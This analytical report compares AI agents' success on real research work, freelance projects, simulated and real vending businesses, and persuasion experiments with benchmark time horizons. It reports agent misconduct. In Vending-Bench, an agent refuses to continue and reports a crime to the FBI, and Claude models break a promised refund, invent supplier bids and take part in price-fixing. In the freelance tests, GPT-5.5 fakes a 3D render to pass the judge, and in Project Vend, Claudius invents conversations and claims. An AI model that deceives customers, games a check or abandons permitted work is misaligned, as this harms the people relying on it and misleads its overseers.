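METR wrote its judgment tasks to test models, whereas researchers inside AI companies give agents work because they need the result. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often those agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers January to July, and its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on November 18, extends the data to October. Google published a similar chart in October when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon.

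Nobody tidied these tasks up for an agent, so the figures come closer than any benchmark to an effective horizon for research work. But unlike the tasks in the experiments with reduced instructions, these have no tidy versions for comparison.

### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

The figures cover coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which staff use to write code, run experiments, track down errors and answer questions. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

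An agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines past work and sorts it into categories, judges whether each task succeeded. It has to find a ground truth, meaning evidence of how the work turned out. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a training script that keeps crashing, and the next run gets past the point of the crash, the fix worked. If the researcher asks which of two experiments looks more promising and then moves on, there may be nothing to judge the answer by.

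OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September charts. If a quarter of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere between about 35% and 60%. These tasks probably include many with the sparsest feedback, so the published rates, like benchmark scores, mostly describe work that somebody could check.

Task length is also an estimate. OpenAI sorts tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", but in September it did not specify who makes the estimate (probably the classifier) or whether the human already knows the code. METR, by contrast, timed people on many of its shorter tasks.

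The September figures count a task as a success even if a person intervened. Over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The November summary describes tasks that agents complete "on their own", which suggests a stricter count. If the November count still included tasks with interventions, and these still made up over half of the successes, agents would have finished fewer than 18% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks in October without help.

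In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an analysis of data from both companies, Ramez Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November report. Rates from the two reports are therefore not directly comparable.

OpenAI probably counts a request that nobody could have fulfilled as a failure. Its September description has no separate category for such requests. Naam also raises the company's figures to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, an adjustment that would make no sense if OpenAI had already excluded those cases. A failure may therefore come from a weak agent, a vague request, a broken tool or an unanswerable question, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

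### Success by length and by kind of work

OpenAI gives success rates for two bands of task length:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than tidy benchmarks would suggest. The logistic curve with a horizon of 40 hours (about the working week in METR's November update) and a slope of 0.6 predicts 91% success in the middle of the shorter band and 84% in the middle of the longer one.

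OpenAI also breaks the rates down by kind of work. The table combines figures from its summary with two more reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
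| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The task with the highest rate has a dynamic environment, because a training run continues whether or not the agent acts and its measurements can turn bad at any moment. But the agent also gets a steady stream of numbers, and a crashed run is easy to recognise. A changing environment may do little harm when feedback is this plentiful. The low rate for building training and evaluation environments fits METR's finding that models design poor evaluations.

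Differences in task length could also explain part of the spread. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks. If length alone explained that gap, the serving tasks would have to be about 16 times as long, assuming a slope of 0.6, for example 2.7 hours instead of 10 minutes. Some monitoring tasks probably do take only 10 minutes, so messiness probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

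TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a coarser breakdown, by phase of research. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The high rates for communication and analysis are surprising, since one might expect judgment to matter most in those phases. One possible reason is that a summary can be good enough without being excellent, while code for a large system fails if one part is wrong. Another is that errors in a summary are easier to miss. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

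In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. The company also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas in both models.

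### What Google published

Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether agents are improving. Naam reads the chart as showing that agents at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, succeed 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person about nine minutes.

Google's other figures measure how much work people leave entirely to agents. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff handed only 11.9% of pull requests completely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how often it can finish a job. Google's figures are not success rates in OpenAI's sense, because they include changes that nobody tried to delegate, whereas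 OpenAI counts only tasks that people gave to agents. The 11.9% could rise because agents improved or because engineers became more willing to delegate.

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. iXBT reports that the assessment rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who said people are still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. Argon also solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

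Google's index of its models' abilities, which combines 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, up from 0.091, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The index could rise quickly even if agents struggled with the laboratory's daily work, so it neither supports nor undermines the nine-minute figure. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that the safety report often gives scores without explaining them well enough for readers to interpret.

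### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam compared these real-work figures with what benchmarks imply for the same kind of model. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR has tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A model's ECI score therefore gives an estimate of its horizon on METR's tasks, even if METR hasn't tested it.

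| | 80% horizon at work | Benchmark estimate is longer by | Implied benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment | 16 minutes | 33 times | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | 6.2 hours |

The last column follows from the other two. Naam also compares the data with the original "AI 2027" scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI rapidly automates its own development, and finds that it overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. The forecasters had said that benchmark horizons might be much longer than real ones, and they have since revised their forecasts.

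Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for bad requests and tool errors but not Google's, and the two companies may estimate human time differently. The difference between their figures is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has better agents.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain because it is extrapolated. METR's longest 80% horizon on Naam's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the estimate of 8.8 hours extends the rule to more than double that length. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, as an outside reanalysis may imply, Naam's factor of 33 shrinks to about 3.

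His more consequential claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the horizon for real tasks would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half if it doubled every three and a half months, or about eight years if it doubled every 19 months.

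### A rough check with two bands

OpenAI's two bands are enough to fit a logistic curve for March and another for October. What follows is rough arithmetic on rounded figures, and neither OpenAI nor Naam has published it. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the 2-to-4-hour band is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours and the middle of the 4-to-8-hour band is 5.7 hours. The second is twice the first, so the slope is just the difference between the two logits:

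β = logit(p_short) − logit(p_long)

The horizons then follow from the success rate on the shorter band:

log₂ h50 = log₂ 2.8 + logit(p_short) / β

log₂ h80 = log₂ h50 − 1.39 / β

In October the logits are −0.16 and −0.62, so β is 0.46. The 50% horizon is 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, at 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is another 3.0 doublings lower, at 16 minutes. In March, β was 0.69, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon was 13 minutes.

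On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This appears to confirm Naam's claim. The 16 minutes also match his figure for OpenAI, but the match must be partly a coincidence, because he first raised OpenAI's success rates and the calculation above leaves them unchanged.

The 80% horizon estimates are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates. Neither band comes near 80% success, so the calculation extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those OpenAI's figures describe. Rounding of the percentages alone means the horizon could be 9 to 17 minutes for March and 12 to 21 minutes for October. If agents had done worse in October, succeeding at 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would come out at 36 minutes instead of 16. This is because a lower success rate on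 long tasks makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 80% at a longer task length.

The apparent stagnation comes entirely from the slope falling from 0.69 to 0.46. A single slope worked best for METR's models, so it makes sense to try one here. A shared slope of 0.58 reproduces all four published rates to within two percentage points and gives a very different estimate of growth.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time of 80% horizon |
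|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One slope for both months | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Separate slopes, and a fifth of requests impossible | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

The last row shows the horizons if one request in five fails whatever the agent does, because the request makes no sense or a tool breaks. Success rates on the other four fifths are then 29% and 16% in March and 58% and 44% in October, and the horizons apply only to those tasks. Such failures flatten the curve and hide progress at high success rates, much as failures on trivially easy tasks did in METR's own data. The one-fifth share is a guess, but agents failed 21% of the time even at monitoring training runs, where they did best.

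Benchmark horizons should have grown by a factor of three to four over the same seven months. The ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's version of the index by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that is 1.6 to 1.9 doublings over seven months. The gap between benchmarks and real tasks at 80% success widened by a factor of two to three with separate slopes, but not at all with a single slope.

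Naam had OpenAI's monthly series, so his claim may rest on more evidence than four rounded percentages. Results on short tasks would best distinguish the two readings. On 15-minute tasks, separate slopes imply that success rose from 77% to 81% between March and October, whereas a single slope implies a rise from 68% to 87%.

The claim that real horizons are much shorter than benchmark horizons has stronger support. At 50% success the curve needs little extrapolation, and all three rows give October horizons between 2.2 and 4.1 hours, which are 10 to 18 times shorter than the working week in METR's update.

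### Insiders' hours and newcomers' hours

Some of that difference may arise because METR measures tasks by the hours they take newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, each of its hours corresponds to several of METR's. Naam mentions that experts can be up to ten times faster than newcomers, and in METR's own repository they were 5 to 18 times faster.

Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 leaves about 7, and dividing it by 18 leaves about 2. Dividing by 5 is probably better, because newcomers' disadvantage seems to shrink as tasks get longer. For the 50% horizon, dividing the factor of 10 to 18 by 5 leaves 2 to 4, which is about how much maintainers' stricter standards shortened the horizon for small patches.

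This correction applies only if the estimates assume an insider. An AI classifier that estimates a task's length from the request may well assume a generic engineer, in which case its hours are closer to METR's and most of the gap is real. OpenAI could settle this by timing staff who know the relevant code, and staff who don't, on a sample of the tasks.

### Who chooses the tasks

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

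There are signs of such a shift. According to OpenAI's September report, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August, every category had grown, but the growth stood out in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest published success rates. OpenAI measured this in tokens, the small units of text that models produce, so the share of tasks may have changed by a different amount.

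Researchers have also started to give agents higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower success rates. Cheap parallel agents could lower them too, by changing how people use agents. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Someone with 16 agents may give several of them tasks that are unlikely to succeed and that a person would never have been asked to try, and may not word each request carefully.

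OpenAI's researchers presumably hold back the tasks on which AI would help least, whereas developers in METR's second trial held back those on which it would help most. If so, agents would succeed at fewer than 46% of randomly chosen 2-to-4-hour tasks from OpenAI's work, and the gap between their performance on that work and on benchmarks is larger than Naam's comparison suggests.

### Companies measuring themselves

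The companies reporting these rates chose the method, ran the classifier and picked what to publish. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the rates. OpenAI gains from looking like the leader in automated research, but high rates also invite regulation. Google's finding that AI has not significantly accelerated its research rests on evidence from its own staff and supports its judgment that the risk is low.

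In September, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Based on the October curve with separate slopes, agents would succeed at about 17% of tasks that take 24 working hours. This is compatible with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition sets no success rate and allows for human direction.

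The same caution applies to evidence that researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 members of the research organisation, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Twenty-seven of 28 researchers told OpenAI that they would rather have its latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These answers are hypothetical, and the employer that collected them sells the product. Even taken at face value, they are consistent with an 80% horizon of a quarter of an hour, because agents that fail often can still be very useful if researchers can spot failures quickly and trying again takes little of their time.

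Companies can allow outside checks but limit what the public learns from them. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. He also notes that Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison of two companies leaves out one of the strongest developers of coding agents.

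## Earning money: freelance projects and agent-run businesses

A researcher at OpenAI who gets poor work from an agent can correct the work or run the agent again. But a freelancer's client usually pays only for acceptable work, and a shop that sells below cost loses money whether or not anyone notices. Tests of agents on paid projects and in small businesses are the closest evidence so far on how well agents could acquire resources.

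### Freelance work that people had already done

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, a paper from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, input files and the finished work a professional delivered. The projects include animated adverts, floor plans, 3D models, browser games and sound effects.

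The professionals reported how long each project took and what they earned. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

Three evaluators independently compare the agent's result as a whole with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The majority verdict counts. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

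The projects are tidy in most other respects. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief was complete and told the agents not to ask questions. They excluded work that needs a team or contact with the client, and work whose quality shows only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could automate whole professions. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped most writing work because AI could already do much of it, so not all the exclusions make the index easier.

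### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total of about $144,000.

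By July 2026 the best rate had reached 16.1%, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The gap between 16.1% and 15.8% may come from the number of projects counted, since 38 of 240 is 15.8% and 37 of the 230 in the private test set is 16.1%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional applications, whereas the 2025 setup had a default limit of one hour. They also worked with a second agent that reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The reviews gave the agents some of the feedback that was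 missing from the project brief.

In 2025 an attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average. In 2026 the budget was up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average project's price. Actual spending was lower, since the researchers set the limits so that few attempts would reach them. The index also leaves out the work of finding clients, which freelancers have to do.

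The researchers also tried automatic scoring, using an AI agent that opened and judged the files. They calibrated the agent on earlier models, for which it matched the human evaluators' average rate of 3.3%. It then gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human evaluators. Under the conversion rule with a slope of 0.6, that error alone would triple the estimated horizon. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still weak at operating such software.

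### What horizon do these rates imply?

If every project took the median 11.5 hours, the logistic curve would give these horizons:

| Model | Automation rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 6 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Manus | 2.5% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
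| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 43 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1.7 hours | 38 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, 39 times the 18 minutes in the table. The factor for GPT-5 is about 20. With the flatter slope, both factors exceed 200.

The estimates are least precise where the success rate is close to zero. Manus succeeded in 6 of 240 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9% to 5.4%. Even if the slope is exactly 0.6, that puts its horizon between 3 and 25 minutes. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives a range of 1.1 to 2.5 hours.

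Errors in judging also matter more when success rates are near zero. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. As a better check, two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no good work that evaluators had rejected. Even so, up to 5.8% of verdicts could be wrongful rejections. An error rate that high would raise Manus's success rate from 2.5% to about 8% and its time horizon from 10 minutes to about 40.

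Nobody measured how often a second freelancer's work would pass the same comparison. If it passed 68% of the time, as merged patches did when maintainers reviewed them a second time, Fable 5's adjusted rate would be 23% and its horizon 2.9 hours.

A more basic problem with the table is that the conversion rule assumes agents do worse on projects that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly with human time. The rule divides by the slope of this trend, which is zero when success rates are flat. The Center concludes that time-horizon analysis does not suit this mix of work. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but still beyond current models, while models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

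Success rates might still be lower for longer projects within one kind of work, such as 3D modelling, but Fable 5's 38 successes are spread over 23 categories, which leaves too few in each to tell.

The table is therefore better evidence that freelance work is hard for agents than it is of how long a project they can handle. It also doesn't separate messiness from other sources of difficulty. Many projects require an agent to look at images or video and use graphical software, and the 40- to 100-fold drop that METR found on screen-based tasks could by itself explain the gap between the index and METR's suite.

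### A simulated vending machine

The freelance index leaves out consequences that arrive days after a decision. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation built around them. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, wanted a job made of easy steps that an agent must keep doing well for a long time. They also wanted the job to test whether a model can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

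The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them, orders goods and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, stocks the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. A formula determines each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week.

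Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the last 30,000 of them but can keep notes. Its score is its net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Each model had five runs, and one person with no experience of the simulation had a single run, working for five hours.

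| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day of last sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, earned more than the human on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst run.

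Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have beaten the human's $844 in one to three of its five runs. If the job counts as a five-hour task, the conversion rule with a slope of 0.6 gives a very rough horizon of one to eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, had a horizon of 59 minutes on METR's suite. So this result gives no sign that a long, changing job shortens the horizon, though five runs and one beginner are very little evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept selling for longer than the human did, which gave it more time to earn.

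If a person takes five hours to work through 67 simulated days, a simulated year would take them about 27 hours. An agent that ran the machine well for a simulated year would have done less than a week's human work, so its time horizon would be nowhere near a year.

### How the runs went off course

The bad runs often began with the same small mistake. A supplier confirmed a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They came later in the day, so its attempt to stock the machine failed. A person would have waited a few hours or checked again the next day.

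Some agents tried to solve problems that didn't exist. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused to continue, saying the matter now belonged to the police. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". It had checked for the goods only once, before they arrived. In one run, o3-mini began describing its commands instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

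Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. A wrong belief about the state of the shop seems to matter more, because each later decision builds on it. An agent with a 1% chance each day of going off course for good would have an even chance of lasting 67 days and a 3% chance of lasting a year.

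Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash treated its business as failed for hundreds of messages. It then noticed the date on a delivery email that had been in its inbox the whole time, worked out that the goods had arrived after it first tried to stock them, and began selling again.

### Higher balances in the second version

Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, which Epoch AI describes as closer to real business. Every run now covers a simulated year. Some suppliers act against the agent's interests, deliveries arrive late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

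TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

The record is still only about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs, which designed the simulation, estimates a strong human strategy could earn. In the first version, the best model beat the human, but that comparison used a beginner's actual run, so the two results don't show that agents have since fallen behind people. A real shopkeeper who didn't know the simulation's rules might earn far less than $63,000.

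The balances also include money that the agents made dishonestly. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, although it still took part in price-fixing. Fable 5 behaved more like the earlier models again, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A model can therefore rank lower because it is more honest, even if it is just as good at running a shop.

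A separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents in one market, where they can email each other, trade and send money. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a round in July with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round isn't enough to tell which agent is better, especially when the top two finished so close together.

Other researchers have built simulations of supermarkets and online stores. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that an agent's final balance shows little about why it did well or badly, and relates performance to how the agent runs each of its sites. Knowing when each run went wrong, and whether the agent could have noticed, would help even more in measuring time horizons.

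### A real shop that lost money

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. They called the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

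Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, the agent running the shop. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large stock of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. *Here’s What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, puts the total loss at nearly 20% of that value in about a month.

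Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. An employee asked why it gave a staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times, although its email tool couldn't send real emails. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

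### Better models, tools and procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By the end, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin and had expanded to New York and London.

Besides changing the model, the researchers let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. They also made it look up costs and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that helped most.

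A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold printed clothing and other branded goods, did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

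Because so much changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, though they found other ways to trick it. One persuaded Claudius that staff had elected an employee chief executive, and the researchers had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until someone told them that US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

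Wall Street Journal journalists also tested the shop. Futurism reports that their agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### What live customers and late consequences add

The first Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula. They bought less when prices rose, but they couldn't haggle, lie or start a trend of asking for metal cubes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on average in that simulation, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, lost money running a real shop. The two setups differed in tools, goals and duration, so the comparison is only suggestive. But many of Claudius's losses came from customer requests that couldn't have occurred in the simulation.

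The real shop also gave better feedback in one respect, because customers told Claudius directly that its staff discount made no sense and that nobody would pay $3 for a drink that was free in the fridge next to it. Claudius kept the drink's price and soon brought back the discounts, so sparse feedback doesn't explain these mistakes. With the metal cubes, however, Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, and nothing in the conversation showed that the sale was a bad one. It sold at a loss less often after the researchers showed it purchase prices, which is consistent with missing feedback having been part of the problem.

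Bad decisions also have longer-lasting effects in a real business. After Claudius gave one customer a discount code, others used it to argue for lower prices. In the simulation, the customer who never got the promised refund had no colleagues to warn. An agent that cheats its customers may therefore look more profitable in a simulated year than it would be in an office where everyone can message each other.

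Anthropic's staff were unusual customers because many of them deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave. Staff at an ordinary office would probably test it less, but a business open to the public would also attract professional scammers.

Neither phase of Project Vend shows what an agent could earn alone. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines at several companies, where agents make all the business decisions and can pay Andon Labs' staff to restock and help with orders. In Project Vend, people also rescued the agents from bad deals, and in the second phase Claudius still could not pay for purchases without a person's approval. The profits in that phase therefore came from a business with human supervisors, and nobody has measured how much time those supervisors spent on it.

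## Dealing with people and institutions

Claudius's customers came to its shop because they wanted something, but an agent that raises money, recruits volunteers or lobbies an official has to persuade people who may not want to hear from it. The best controlled experiments on this cover single conversations. Public demonstrations cover work that takes weeks, but there is almost no evidence on influencing institutions.

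### Fourteen minutes to change someone's mind

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation with a persuader had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

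The researchers tried to make the human side strong. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead |
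|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

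Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI. Their improvement on their earlier results was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' reply length and speed. Without these limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation also fell under the limits, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how far opinions moved. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can give someone in a quarter of an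 hour, which requires little planning.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

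Conditions in these experiments were close to ideal for a language model. Participants replied about every two minutes and had agreed to sit through the conversation. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tidy tasks, so a 14-minute conversation is short for it. The experiments show that a task can depend on another person's decision without becoming hard for a model. We can't estimate a time horizon from them because all the conversations were short.

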